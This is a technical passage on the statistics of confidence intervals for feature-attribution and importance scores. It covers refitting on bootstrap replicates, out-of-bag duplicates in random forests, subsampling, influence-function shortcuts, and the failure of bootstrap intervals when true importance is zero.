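A test of the resampling intervals used a known function with two continuous and two categorical features, and plotted coverage against average width for one feature as the settings varied. Up to about 80% coverage, the resampling intervals were as wide as standard regression intervals with the same coverage. Beyond that, the regression intervals widened with little gain in coverage, while coverage of the resampling intervals continued to rise. An adapted BayesLIME, limited to the stored data and allowed to fit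 polynomials, did not exceed 80% coverage without impractically wide intervals. Both BayesLIME and the regression method treat the polynomial's misfit as random noise, which is a poor assumption when the neighbourhood is large.

Ahn and colleagues avoid the term "confidence interval" because the polynomial is only an approximation and no coverage level is guaranteed. The intervals also call for caution because their width depends on c, the fraction of the neighbourhood in each subset. For an estimate that behaves like an average, the spread of the subset estimates is √((1 − c)/c) times the standard error. The spread equals the standard error when c is 0.5, but is only a third of it when c is 0.9, the value Ahn and colleagues used on two of their three real datasets. An analyst can estimate sampling error by using half the neighbourhood in each subset or by rescaling the spread.

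The method also needs many nearby inputs. One of the real datasets describes emails by 57 features, so a full quadratic has 1,711 coefficients. Ahn and colleagues used neighbourhoods of 150 emails, too few for a unique least-squares fit without dropping terms or adding a penalty. The simulation is better evidence for the method than the applications to real data.

### Variation between trained models

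None of these intervals measures how much the score would change if the model were retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports an experiment with 50 models trained on the same data with different seeds and explained on the same test set. The order of importance was unstable for 23% of feature pairs, and for the worst pair it flipped about half the time. Using more coalitions, background records or test inputs would narrow each model's intervals but would not eliminate the differences between models' attributions.

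Intervals computed with the model held fixed miss variation between models, and this is clearest when the explanation method has no random error. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) explains logistic regressions with a deterministic version of SHAP and scores every fit on the same 200 patients. An interval for the explainer's error would have zero width, yet the explanations still varied with the strength of the training penalty.

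## Refitting the model on each replicate

An analyst has to retrain the model to find out how much an attribution score depends on the training data. The full procedure has four steps.

1. Draw a replicate of the training data by resampling or reweighting the units.
2. Train the model from scratch on the replicate, repeating every step that used the data, such as imputation, feature selection and tuning.
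3. Compute the attribution scores on held-out data that this model did not train on.
4. Repeat until there are B sets of scores, and take their standard deviation or percentiles.

The spread of the scores now includes learner variance. If step 3 also resamples the held-out units, the spread includes the error from choosing those units. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), a paper on classifying eye-movement recordings, notes that resampling participants while keeping their scores fixed gives intervals that are too narrow when refitting would change the classifier.

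Each replicate should also repeat any averaging behind the reported score. Suppose an analyst reports the average over R = 5 models trained with different seeds, but trains only one model per replicate. If v is the variance between seeds, it adds v/5 to the variance of the reported average but v to the variance of each replicate. The bootstrap variance is then too large by v(1 − 1/R), or 0.8v. The eye-movement paper corrects for an excess of this form.

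### Retraining wildfire models 1,000 times

*Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution* (Chou, Zeger and Huynh, 2026) estimates what share of the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California is due to human-induced warming, which is what "attribution" means in climate science. The data cover 17,910 fire days from 2003 to 2020, and on 380 of them (2.12%) a fire grew by more than 10,000 acres. The models predict such growth from weather and land features. Each day also has a pre-industrial version, with a different temperature and dryness but the same wind, rain and terrain. The score is one minus the ratio of the average pre-industrial risk to the observed 2.12%, so it is in effect an attribution score for a group of features.

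For each replicate, Chou and colleagues draw 17,910 days with replacement, keeping the two versions of a day together, then retrain the models and recompute the score. They repeat this 1,000 times and take the percentile interval of the 1,000 scores.

| Model | Share of risk due to warming | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 15.4% | 11.8% to 20.0% |
| Random forest | 17.4% | 13.9% to 21.6% |
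| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 21.2% | 5.9% to 26.6% |
| Logistic regression | 19.5% | 15.6% to 23.2% |
| Elastic net | 19.6% | 15.8% to 23.6% |
| Ensemble of all five | 17.5% | 9.7% to 27.0% |

The ensemble's share of 17.5% corresponds to a pre-industrial risk of 1.75%. XGBoost's interval is almost three times as wide as logistic regression's, so its estimate depends much more on which days it was trained on. Keeping the models fixed would have hidden this dependence.

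Refitting did not make the intervals reliable, however. Chou and colleagues simulated fire data with a known risk ratio and computed nominal 95% intervals from 100 refits of LightGBM. The intervals contained the true ratio in 68% of simulations. The estimates had little bias on average, so if their errors were roughly normal, the intervals were about half as wide as they should have been. These estimates included a correction for the model's prediction errors, weighted to suit the cooler climate. Without the weights, coverage fell to 2%. A model that is wrong about the cooler climate is wrong in a similar way after every refit, so the spread of the refits does not reflect that error.

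Many of the 380 extreme days in the real data belong to the same fires, which Chou and colleagues list as a limitation. Their bootstrap still draws single days, and drawing whole fires instead would probably widen the intervals.

The intervals also leave out uncertainty from the choice of learning algorithm. That choice matters little for the aggregate, where the largest risk ratio from the six models was about 1.2 times the smallest. But on a typical day of extreme growth, the largest was 4.7 times the smallest, and on two thirds of such days some models estimated that warming had raised the risk while others estimated that it had lowered it.

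### Copies in both training and test data

Drawing with replacement duplicates some rows. If the analyst splits the data into training and test parts after resampling, copies of the same row can land in both, so the model is tested on rows it was trained on. In ten-fold cross-validation, for example, the model trains on nine tenths of the rows and predicts the rest. The number of training copies of a given test row is approximately Poisson with mean 0.9, so about 1 − e^(−0.9), or 59%, of the test rows have at least one copy in the training part.

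A flexible model fits these copies closely, so it predicts the test rows too well. *Cheap subsampling bootstrap confidence intervals with applications to longitudinal causal inference* (2025) demonstrates this with 1,000 simulated observations and one feature. On a bootstrap sample, cross-validation gave a random forest an AUC (the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) of 64.8%. The correctly specified model got 56.9%, although no model can outperform it on new data.

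Duplicated patients also inflate permutation importance. If a forest was trained on a copy of a patient, it predicts that patient well partly because every feature value matches. Shuffling any feature the forest splits on breaks the match and raises the loss, even if the feature carries no information about the disease.

Random forests have this problem even when the analyst doesn't split the data into training and test sets, because each tree is trained on its own bootstrap sample. About 36.8% of the units are left out of a given tree's sample. These are the tree's out-of-bag units, and Breiman's original permutation importance uses them as test data. If the analyst grows the forest on data that have already been bootstrapped, those data contain copies, so a tree may be trained on one copy of a patient while another copy is among its out-of-bag units.

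Ishwaran and Lu (2018), in *Standard errors and confidence intervals for variable importance in random forest regression*, work out how many clean out-of-bag units remain. In a large sample, the number of copies of a unit in the analyst's bootstrap sample is approximately Poisson with mean 1, so it equals l with probability e^(−1)/l!. A tree then makes n draws from that sample and misses all l copies with probability (1 − l/n)ⁿ, which is approximately e^(−l). A clean out-of-bag unit must be in the analyst's sample at least once and the tree must miss every copy:

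P(clean) = Σ e^(−1)/l! · e^(−l), over l = 1, 2, 3, …

Including l = 0 would make the sum exp(−(1 − 1/e)), or 0.531, the probability that the tree does not train on the unit at all. The term for l = 0 is 1/e, or 0.368, the probability that the unit never entered the analyst's sample. Hence

P(clean) = exp(−(1 − 1/e)) − 1/e = 0.531 − 0.368 = 0.164 (after rounding)

Ordinary forest software would still treat 36.8% of the rows as out-of-bag for each tree. An out-of-bag row is a valid test row only if none of its other copies are in the tree's training data. This has probability 0.531, so 47% of the out-of-bag rows are not valid test rows.

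### The 0.164 bootstrap and subsampling

Ishwaran and Lu's first remedy, the .164 bootstrap, tests each tree only on its clean out-of-bag units and counts each unit once. The standard error is the standard deviation of the importance over many bootstrapped forests. The method is slow and uses less than half the usual test data. In a forest of 1,000 trees, about 164 contribute to the importance for any one patient, compared with 368 in an ordinary forest.

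Their second remedy is subsampling. The analyst draws b of the n units without replacement, so there are no copies, grows an ordinary forest on them, and repeats this K times. Since an estimate from b units has about n/b times the variance of one from n units, the variance estimate needs rescaling:

subsampling variance = (b/n) · (1/K) · Σ(θ̂ₖ − mean of the θ̂ₖ)²

A variant, the delete-d jackknife, measures the deviations from the full-data importance θ̂:

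delete-d variance = (b/(n − b)) · (1/K) · Σ(θ̂ₖ − θ̂)²

Small forests tend to underrate strong features, and the second formula adds the square of that bias, so its standard errors are larger.

Ishwaran and Lu compared the three methods on 12 simulated regression problems, each with 250 observations and 20 features. They used 100 replicates per method and took the true standard errors from 1,000 fresh datasets. With subsamples of about √n = 16 observations, the .164 bootstrap estimated the standard errors best but took hundreds of times as long. Plain subsampling underestimated the standard errors of the strongest features. With n^(3/4) = 63 observations, both subsampling methods beat the .164 bootstrap.

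At this larger size, nominal 90% intervals from subsampling averaged 92% coverage, while those from the other two methods averaged 97%. All three methods gave overly wide intervals for features with little importance, which makes an analyst less likely to select those features by mistake. In classification problems the jackknife had better coverage than subsampling, perhaps because more of the features had moderate effects.

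Ishwaran and Lu recommend the jackknife with b = √n, mainly for speed. Their software uses the same size by default, according to its documentation page *Subsample Forests for VIMP Confidence Intervals*, and offers the double bootstrap as a slower option. For a few hundred patients, however, their own results favour b = n^(3/4), which takes little extra computation.

A different calculation applies when the reported score is itself an average over m refits, each trained on one part of the data and tested on the rest. Dividing the standard deviation S of the m scores by √m gives a standard error that is too small, because the refits share training data, as Ewald and colleagues point out. The Nadeau-Bengio correction, which *xplainfi* offers, uses

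SE² = (1/m + n_test/n_train) · S²

With ten refits that each train on two thirds of the data, the bracketed sum is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 instead of 0.1, so the standard error is 2.4 times the uncorrected value. More refits reduce only the first term. Golchian and Wright caution that the correction is valid only under strong assumptions, which real data often violate, but it still improves the variance estimate.

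### Splitting first, then weighting

Splitting the data before resampling also solves the duplicate problem. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) divides the original observations into training and test sets, then gives each observation its bootstrap count. All copies of an observation stay in the same set, though the sizes of the two sets vary between replicates.

With the Bayesian bootstrap this order is compulsory. Dirichlet weights create no copies, but every unit has a positive weight, so each model trains on all the units it receives and none are left for testing. For the 918 heart-disease patients, the researcher would first reserve her 367 test patients. Each replicate then gives the other 551 patients Dirichlet weights in the training loss:

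θ_w = the parameters that minimise Σ wᵢ · ℓ(zᵢ, θ)

where ℓ(zᵢ, θ) is the loss on patient i. A second, independent set of weights goes on the test patients when she averages their loss increases. Many training programs accept weights directly. The result describes models trained on 551 patients, and it depends on one particular split.

Forests are an exception if each tree draws its sample from the original patients, with the Dirichlet weights as selection probabilities, because the patients a tree misses are then clean test data. A tree misses a patient of weight w with probability about e^(−nw), which averages 1/2. The missed patients have lower weights on average and carry about a quarter of the total weight, so the importance calculation has to weight them accordingly. This variant would need to be tested in a simulation like Ishwaran and Lu's before anyone relied on it.

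Each refit also has less information than the original fit, even when the resampling uses weights. An ordinary replicate contains about 63% of the distinct units. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), which refits calibration models on each resample of 300 agent runs, gives this as a reason why the intervals may be slightly too wide. A common measure of effective sample size, 1/Σwᵢ², is about n/2 for both bootstraps. A weak feature that the original model uses may therefore drop out of many refits, and the replicates will then centre below the original score.

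### RoSHAP

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, use refits to rank features. Each run trains a model on a bootstrap sample and computes SHAP values for the observations that the sample left out. These never entered the training data, so they are clean. The score of feature j in that run is the sum of its absolute SHAP values, Uⱼ. Over all runs,

RoSHAPⱼ = (1 − P₀) · m²/s

where P₀ is the share of runs in which Uⱼ is zero, m the median of the other values and s the standard deviation of Uⱼ. A feature ranks high if models use it often, if its contribution is large, and if that contribution varies little between refits.

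To test the method, Xiang and colleagues trained XGBoost classifiers on 600 simulated observations with 1,000 features, ten of which were true signals of decreasing strength.

| | 1,000 refits | 10 refits | Single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals in the top 12 | 8 | 8 | 4 (5 in the paper's table) |
| Rank of the strongest signal | 1 | 2 | 669 |
| Rank of the lowest-ranked signal | 85 | 317 | 670 |

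Ten refits detected the strong signals as well as 1,000 did but were less reliable for the weak ones. The scores from ten refits were also noisy. One signal scored 780 with ten refits and 339 with 1,000.

The single run is a doubtful benchmark. The strongest signal had a SHAP value of zero in that run but contributed in all 1,000 refits. An unlucky training sample is unlikely to explain this, so the single run probably differed in some other way. Because there was also only one simulated dataset, the comparison is weak evidence of how badly a typical single run performs.

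Xiang and colleagues justify using few refits with a theorem that Uⱼ is approximately normal when there are many observations, so its mean and standard deviation fully describe its distribution. The proof assumes that the contributions of feature j to different observations are independent and that no small group of them dominates the variance. Independence is implausible because all the contributions in one run come from the same fitted model. If that model never splits on feature j, they are all zero.

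The simulation results conflict with independence. The weakest-ranked signal had Uⱼ = 0 in 37% of the 1,000 refits, and each refit explained about 221 left-out observations. If their contributions were independent and equally likely to be zero, a 37% chance that all are zero would imply an average of only one nonzero contribution per refit. A single split in a boosted tree normally affects many more observations.

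If the contributions are independent, the variance of Uⱼ is proportional to the number of observations n, and the relative spread shrinks as n rises. If they share a correlation ρ, the design effect 1 + (n − 1)ρ multiplies the variance, and the relative spread levels off at a value that depends on the variation between models. The theorem's variance formula would miss most of this added variance. RoSHAP takes s from the refits rather than the formula, so its rankings still hold, but the dependence invalidates the argument for approximate normality.

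Uⱼ may still be close to normal for strong features. Xiang and colleagues plot histograms for three signals, of which two are close to normal and one is skewed. On a leukaemia dataset with 72 patients and 7,129 gene measurements, they report that a few patients dominate the variance and the theorem's conditions fail, so they estimate the whole distribution from 500 refits instead.

The "cheap bootstrap", which *Cheap subsampling bootstrap confidence intervals with applications to longitudinal causal inference* adapts to subsampling, is a better reason to believe that a few refits can suffice. With B ordinary bootstrap refits, its interval is

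θ̂ ± t · √(Σ(θ̂*ᵦ − θ̂)²/B)

where t is the quantile of Student's t distribution with B degrees of freedom. For ten refits t is 2.23, so the interval is on average only slightly wider than one from a thousand. The method needs the usual large-sample conditions for the bootstrap, but it does not assume that observations explained by one model are independent.

### The influence-function shortcut

For a smooth model, one can approximate a weighted refit without retraining. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (Gibson, 2025) does this for predictions, and the same steps work for attribution scores.

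Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on unit i at the fitted parameters θ̂, and H the average matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian). At the refitted parameters θ_w the weighted gradient is zero. Replacing the gradient by its linear approximation around θ̂, and the weighted Hessian by H, gives

0 ≈ Σ wᵢgᵢ + H(θ_w − θ̂)

The original fit also has a zero gradient, so Σ gᵢ/n = 0, and subtracting it changes nothing. Solving for θ_w gives

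θ_w ≈ θ̂ − H⁻¹ · Σ(wᵢ − 1/n)gᵢ

Now let a be the gradient of the attribution score with respect to the parameters. The influence of unit i on the score is IFᵢ = −aᵀH⁻¹gᵢ, and

score_w ≈ score + Σ(wᵢ − 1/n) · IFᵢ

The influences add up to zero, just like deviations from a mean. The variance of the replicates therefore has the same form as for the weighted mean of patching scores, with influences in place of deviations:

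Var = ΣIFᵢ² / (n(n + 1))

We can check the approximation on the ten patching scores. Their mean, θ̂ = 0.40, minimises the average of the losses ½(xᵢ − θ)², so gᵢ = −(xᵢ − θ̂) and H = 1. The influence of each score is therefore its deviation from 0.40, and the squared deviations add up to 1.40. Dividing by n(n + 1) = 110 gives a variance of 0.0127 and a standard error of 0.113, which matches the Bayesian bootstrap. For the ordinary bootstrap, the divisor is n² = 100. The approximation is exact here because the loss is quadratic. In other models, the error grows with the square of the distance between θ_w and θ̂.

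Gibson describes the approximation as accurate when the weights are close to uniform and recommends it for concentrations of about 1 or more. But at a concentration of 1, a weight's standard deviation is nearly as large as its mean. The approximation then works only if no single unit has much effect on the fit, so that the uneven weights average out. This requires many observations relative to the model's effective number of parameters.

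Neural networks violate the derivation's assumptions in several ways. Training often stops before the gradient reaches zero. Many directions in parameter space barely change the loss, so H is close to singular and its inverse is unstable. A large network's Hessian is too big to compute, and the usual diagonal approximations ignore how parameters depend on one another. Most importantly, the shortcut omits variation between training seeds because it stays near one solution, while retraining may reach a different one with different attributions.

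Gibson's results with networks are mixed. On a small regression problem, the shortcut and full retraining gave nearly identical intervals. On 5,000 records of California house prices, nominal 95% prediction intervals contained 89.1% of the prices. Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network at prediction time, reached 94.7% in an eighth of the time. These intervals are for predictions, but attribution scores often depend on gradients or on differences between predictions, which may change more under retraining than the predictions do.

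The shortcut does not apply to trees, since a small change in the weights can move a split and change the prediction abruptly. A forest averages over many such changes, and its trees are already fit to resamples of the data. Wager, Hastie and Efron (2014), in *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests*, use these existing trees to estimate the standard error of the forest's prediction. Their infinitesimal jackknife measures a training unit's influence by the covariance, across trees, between the number of times the unit appears in a tree's resample and that tree's prediction. The number of trees has to grow in proportion to n. Ishwaran and Lu could not use this method for permutation importance, which depends on prediction error. The method should work for a SHAP value with a fixed background, because a forest's SHAP value is the average of its trees' SHAP values.

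### Interval-valued SHAP for trees

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, avoid refitting by keeping every split and varying only the values in the leaves. With the splits and the background distribution fixed, a SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf values. In a classification tree, a leaf's value is the share of its training observations that belong to the target class. Zhu and colleagues add a few imaginary observations of unknown class. If a leaf has N observations, of which k are in the class, and receives m imaginary ones, its value can lie anywhere between

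k/(N + m) and (k + m)/(N + m)

For a leaf with 20 of 60 observations in the class, one imaginary observation gives a range of 0.328 to 0.344. The user chooses the total number of imaginary observations, typically two. The wide ("pessimistic") version of the interval places them where they change the SHAP value most. A greedy algorithm finds this placement exactly for a single tree by adding each observation to the leaf where it has the largest effect. For a forest, its interval may be wider than necessary.

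In one example, a tree predicted that a patient did not have diabetes. Glucose had an absolute SHAP value of 0.137 (interval 0.133 to 0.141), and body mass index had 0.130 (0.122 to 0.135). These intervals overlap, but both are well above the interval for age, the third feature (0.053 to 0.073). Glucose and body mass index are therefore the top two features for this tree, but their order is uncertain.

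Zhu and colleagues retrained models on 100 bootstrap samples for each of four medical and physical datasets to see whether the intervals reflect the effect of retraining. For every explained case, they ranked the features once by interval width and once by the range of SHAP values across the refits. The average rank correlation was 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees and 0.80 to 0.92 for forests. It is probably lower for single trees because retraining changes their splits, which the method holds fixed.

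The intervals for forests may still have the wrong width despite the high correlations, because rank correlation ignores scale and the width depends on how many imaginary observations the user adds. Large SHAP values also tend to vary more in absolute terms, so ranking features by the size of their SHAP values might predict the bootstrap range nearly as well. Zhu and colleagues do not report that comparison. The intervals can quickly identify the features whose scores are most likely to change, and a smaller number of refits can then measure how much those scores change.

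## Where resampling gives wrong intervals: zero importance, absolute values and biased estimates

Many importance measures cannot be negative, because they are absolute values, squares or shares of explained variance. If the true importance is zero, a percentile interval for such a measure usually excludes zero, however large the sample.

### An interval that always misses zero

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate |μ|, the size of a component's mean effect regardless of sign, where μ is the population mean of the patching scores. Suppose also that the component has no effect on average, so |μ| is zero.

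1. Every replicate |x̄*| is zero or positive.
2. A replicate is exactly zero only if the resampled scores cancel exactly. For scores on a continuous scale, this has probability zero.
3. All replicates are therefore positive, and so is their 2.5th percentile, the lower limit of the interval.
4. The interval lies wholly above zero, so its coverage is zero at every n.

The Bayesian bootstrap fails in the same way, since continuous random weights almost never make the scores cancel exactly.

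With 100 prompts, a sample mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.40, the percentile interval for |μ| is about 0.001 to 0.092. The lower end is small enough to round to zero, but a researcher who calls a component important whenever its interval excludes zero would call every component important.

The researcher can easily fix this by bootstrapping the signed mean, which gives an interval of −0.068 to 0.088, and then taking the absolute value of every value in that interval, which gives 0 to 0.088 for |μ|. Whenever the signed interval contains μ, the new one contains |μ|, so its coverage is at least as high.

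Fang and Santos (2014) show in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* that the bootstrap fails here because the absolute value has a kink at zero. When μ is zero, the estimate's error is |x̄|. The bootstrap replaces it with |x̄*| − |x̄|, whose distribution depends on how many standard errors x̄ lies from zero. That number does not shrink as n grows, so the two distributions never converge. More generally, they prove that if an estimate has normal errors in large samples, the usual bootstraps, including the Bayesian one, get the error distribution of a function of that estimate right if and only if the function is differentiable at the true value.

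A percentile interval can fail even when the function being estimated is differentiable. The square of a mean is differentiable at zero, but its slope there is zero and the replicates are still all positive, so the interval excludes the true value of zero. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020), in *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained*, found this failure in simulations that used Shapley values to divide a linear regression's R² (the share of variance it explains) among three features. When all correlations were zero, the percentile intervals had an estimated coverage of 0.

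Their own intervals, from a normal approximation, had coverage close to 100% in that case. The reason is easiest to see with one feature whose sample correlation with the outcome is R. Near zero, the estimated standard error of R² is about 2R/√n, so the interval contains zero whenever R is below 3.92/√n. Since R has a standard error of 1/√n, this happens in 99.99% of samples. These intervals are conservative but give little information about how small the importance is.

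A boundary at zero can also make percentile intervals cover the true value too often. Suppose software reports negative importances as zero, so the estimate is the larger of x̄ and 0. Many replicates are then exactly zero, and the lower limit is positive only if x̄ is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. *A Simple Counterexample to the Bootstrap* (Andrews, 1997) showed that such intervals cover a true value of zero too often. *Asymptotic coverage probabilities of bootstrap percentile confidence intervals for constrained parameters* (Wang, Marriott and Li, 2017) put the coverage of a 95% interval at 97.5% when the true value is within 1.96 standard errors of the boundary. Truncation therefore does much less harm than taking absolute values.

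### The mean absolute SHAP value of an irrelevant feature

The most common summary of SHAP values is their mean absolute value over many inputs. Here the analyst takes absolute values before averaging, so bootstrapping a signed mean is no longer a remedy.

Suppose a feature's true SHAP value is zero for every input, but each estimate has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average absolute value of this noise is

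0.05 · √(2/π) = 0.040

and its standard deviation is 0.05 · √(1 − 2/π) = 0.030. With 1,000 inputs, the standard error is 0.030/√1,000 = 0.00095, and the 95% interval is 0.038 to 0.042. With 10,000 inputs, it is 0.039 to 0.041. More inputs of the same kind only make the wrong answer look more certain. The basic interval does no better, because reflecting such a narrow range about 0.040 leaves it almost unchanged.

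The bias depends on the true size of the SHAP values. In this table, every input has a true SHAP value of the stated size, positive or negative, and the noise is the same as before.

| True size | Mean absolute SHAP, expected estimate | True mean squared SHAP | Mean squared SHAP, expected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.058 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 0.10 | 0.101 | 0.0100 | 0.0125 |
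| 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.0400 | 0.0425 |

Independent noise adds its variance, 0.0025, to the mean square, however large or small the true values are. Noise seriously biases absolute values only when it is large enough to change the sign of many SHAP values.

If the noise comes from sampling coalitions or background records, more computation reduces it. For squares, the analyst can also remove the bias that noise adds by multiplying two independent estimates for each input, as Gnasso does with prediction errors. No function of a normal estimate can do the same for absolute values, because its expected value changes smoothly with the true value, while the absolute value has a kink at zero.

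If the target is the feature's importance in the population, substituting the fitted model for the true regression function adds a further bias, called plug-in bias. Refitting the model on resampled data does not remove it. If each refit adds independent noise as large as the original noise, the noise variance doubles and the replicates centre on 0.056, even further from zero.

Neither problem arises when an auditor examines one fixed model and computes its SHAP values exactly. The mean absolute SHAP value is then an average of known numbers, so resampling the inputs gives a reasonable interval.

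### De-biasing the estimate

Whitehouse and colleagues correct the plug-in bias for the population version of SHAP. Their target is the mean of |φ(X)|^p, where φ(X) is the feature's SHAP value under the true regression function. Setting p = 1 gives the mean absolute value and p = 2 the mean square. For two independent people, with features X and X′ and outcomes Y and Y′, the de-biased score is

|φ̂(X)|^p + γ(X) · [ψ(X, X′) − φ̂(X)] + α(X′) · [Y′ − μ̂(X′)]

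- The first term is the plug-in estimate, computed from an estimated SHAP value φ̂(X).
- The second term corrects errors in φ̂. The quantity ψ(X, X′) is the feature's contribution to the fitted model μ̂ when X′ is the only background record. If μ̂ is right, ψ averages to the true SHAP value. The multiplier γ(X) is the slope of the p-th power, which is 2φ̂(X) for squares.
- The third term corrects errors in μ̂. If the model predicts too low for people like X′, their residuals Y′ − μ̂(X′) are positive on average. The multiplier α(X′) converts these residuals into their effect on the target.

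Suppose p = 2, μ̂ is exact, and φ̂ is 0.25 for an input whose true SHAP value is 0.20. The plug-in term is 0.0625 instead of 0.0400. The second term averages 2 × 0.25 × (0.20 − 0.25) = −0.0250, which brings the total to 0.0375. The correction reduces the error from 0.0225 to −0.0025, which is minus the square of φ̂'s error of 0.05.

Because only squared errors and products of errors remain, the models can be much less accurate. The error in φ̂ only has to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), rather than faster than n^(−1/2). The analyst fits φ̂, μ̂, γ and α on separate data, averages the score over all pairs of people in the main sample (499,500 pairs for 1,000 people), and uses an ordinary normal interval.

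The multiplier α is the hardest part to estimate. SHAP evaluates the model on mixtures of two people's features, so α includes ratios of how common each mixture would be under independent mixing to how common it is in the data. The method fails if mixing creates combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

Powers of 2 and above are easier because their slope changes gradually near zero. The slope of the absolute value jumps from −1 to 1, so a tiny error in φ̂ can reverse the correction. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore replace |x| with

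|x| · tanh(β|x|)

which behaves like βx² near zero and like |x| farther out. With β = 20, a SHAP value of 0.20 stays at 0.200, while 0.05 becomes 0.038 and 0.01 becomes 0.002. A larger β reduces this distortion but makes the slope change more abruptly, so β has to grow with n at the right speed. If the nonzero SHAP values have a bounded density near zero, β must grow faster than n^(1/4). The error in φ̂ then has to shrink faster than n^(−3/8), a much stricter requirement than for squares.

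The normal approximation still fails for a feature that is irrelevant to everyone, because the variance in the interval formula tends to zero. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest a minimum value c for the estimated variance, which makes the interval valid but sometimes too wide. The analyst has to choose c, and for an irrelevant feature c alone determines the width.

The intervals from Whitehouse and colleagues have a sound theoretical basis, but their coverage at realistic sample sizes remains untested. The experiments instead measure how well a related correction estimates the SHAP values. They compare an uncorrected method that split the data between its two models with a corrected method that used all the data for both. On simulated data with five correlated features and 500 observations, the mean squared error was 1.745 for the uncorrected method and 0.681 for the corrected one. With 20,000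 observations, the errors were 0.288 and 0.141. Because the methods also differ in how much data each model used, these errors do not isolate the effect of the correction, although Whitehouse and colleagues report that it helped consistently. Using all the data for both models also violates the independence that their interval theory assumes.

### Testing for no importance

Another approach keeps the signs of the individual importances, so that zero is no longer at a boundary. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke, 2026) uses it to study which patient characteristics explain why a treatment helps some patients more than others. Its leave-one-covariate-out measure is the difference between a patient's expected treatment effect given all characteristics and given all but one. Its Shapley measure averages such differences over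 subsets of the other characteristics. Either measure is a function γ(x) that can be positive for some patients and negative for others, and a characteristic has no importance if γ(x) is zero for every patient.

The test works as follows.

1. Estimate each patient's treatment effect with machine-learning models of the outcome and of the probability of treatment.
2. Smooth γ(x) by taking weighted averages over similar patients, and add a first-order bias correction. With a suitable kernel (the function that sets the weights), the smoothed function is zero only if γ is zero.
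3. Write the error of the smoothed estimate as an average of n contributions, one per patient. Resample these contributions with replacement, without refitting any model.
4. For each replicate, compute the squared length of its deviation from the original average, multiplied by n. (Length here is a measure of the size of a whole function.) Let ξ be the 95th percentile.
5. Reject "no importance" if the squared length of the estimated function exceeds ξ/n.

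The confidence set contains every function whose squared distance from the estimate is at most ξ/n. The important choice is to measure, in step 4, the length of the replicate's deviation from the estimate rather than the length of the replicate itself. For a single mean, this means using |x̄* − x̄| instead of |x̄*|, which gives the interval |x̄| ± 1.96 standard errors for |μ|. An interval built this way for the overall importance has the right coverage at zero and tends to be too wide elsewhere. Morzywołek and colleagues also give a less conservative version that treats zero separately. Both versions describe the smoothed function, so their scale depends on the kernel.

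In simulations with 250 to 2,000 patients and five characteristics, the test controlled the false positive rate but had little power in small samples. Sampling 40 orderings of the characteristics worked about as well as computing exact Shapley values. An existing leave-one-out method had too many false positives at these sample sizes but was better at detecting rapidly oscillating effects.

Morzywołek and colleagues also analysed 597 previously infected participants in a COVID-19 vaccine trial. The Shapley measure gave evidence that country and baseline antibody level against the BA.1 strain were important for the vaccine's effect on later antibody levels. The same procedure works for ordinary prediction if the observed outcome replaces the estimated treatment effect.

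### Drawing fewer units

The m-out-of-n bootstrap is a more general fix. It draws m units with replacement, where m is much smaller than n, and otherwise matches the ordinary bootstrap. Subsampling, which the previous section described for random forests, draws without replacement and has similar properties. According to *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018), Swanepoel gave conditions in 1986 under which the m-out-of-n bootstrap works for a sample maximum, and Andrews did so in 2000 for a parameter on a boundary.

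The ordinary bootstrap fails for the sample maximum because most replicates contain the largest observation. Smaller draws help because fewer replicates then contain it, only 1% with 100 draws from 10,000 units. *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) proves that, for a uniform distribution with an unknown upper limit, drawing m of n units works whenever m/n tends to zero.

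The errors need rescaling, as in subsampling. If the estimate's error shrinks like 1/√n, the 95% interval is

θ̂ − √(m/n) · [q(0.975) − θ̂] to θ̂ − √(m/n) · [q(0.025) − θ̂]

where q gives the quantiles of the replicates. Suppose 10,000 prompts have a mean score of 0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.40. With m = 100, the interval for |μ| is −0.007 to 0.002, which contains zero. If μ is zero, such intervals have about 95% coverage.

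These intervals have poor coverage when the true value is close to zero but not exactly zero. In this example, the standard error is 0.004. If the true |μ| is also 0.004, a normal approximation gives a coverage of only 53%, and at 0.02 it is still only 64%. The upper limit is barely above the estimate, so the interval misses the true value whenever the estimate is slightly too low. *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) describes the same difficulty for subsampling when a parameter is within a few standard errors of its boundary. This is a serious weakness because real importances are rarely exactly zero.

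The analyst also has to choose m. The subsampling theory in *On the uniform asymptotic validity of subsampling and the bootstrap* (2012) requires the subsample size to grow while its share of n tends to zero. Both √n and n^0.8 satisfy this, but for 10,000 units they give subsamples of 100 and 1,585. *Bootstrap-Assisted Inference for Generalized Grenander-type Estimators* (2023) found the m-out-of-n bootstrap sensitive to this choice for estimators of monotone functions. In two of three simulation designs, the m-out-of-n bootstrap had worse coverage and interval length than the paper's own method, even though it used the true convergence rate.

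In practice the analyst may not know the rate. The error of a squared mean shrinks like 1/n if the true mean is zero and like 1/√n otherwise, so the right rescaling depends on whether the true mean is zero, which is what the analyst is trying to find out. With m = 100 and n = 10,000, rescaling by √(m/n) makes the interval ten times too wide when the true mean is zero, and rescaling by m/n makes it ten times too narrow when the mean is clearly nonzero.

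Smaller draws do not remove plug-in bias either. *moonboot* (2024), a paper on an R package for the method, applied it to an estimator that does not converge to its target. The nominal 95% interval covered the target only about 52% of the time, regardless of n and m.

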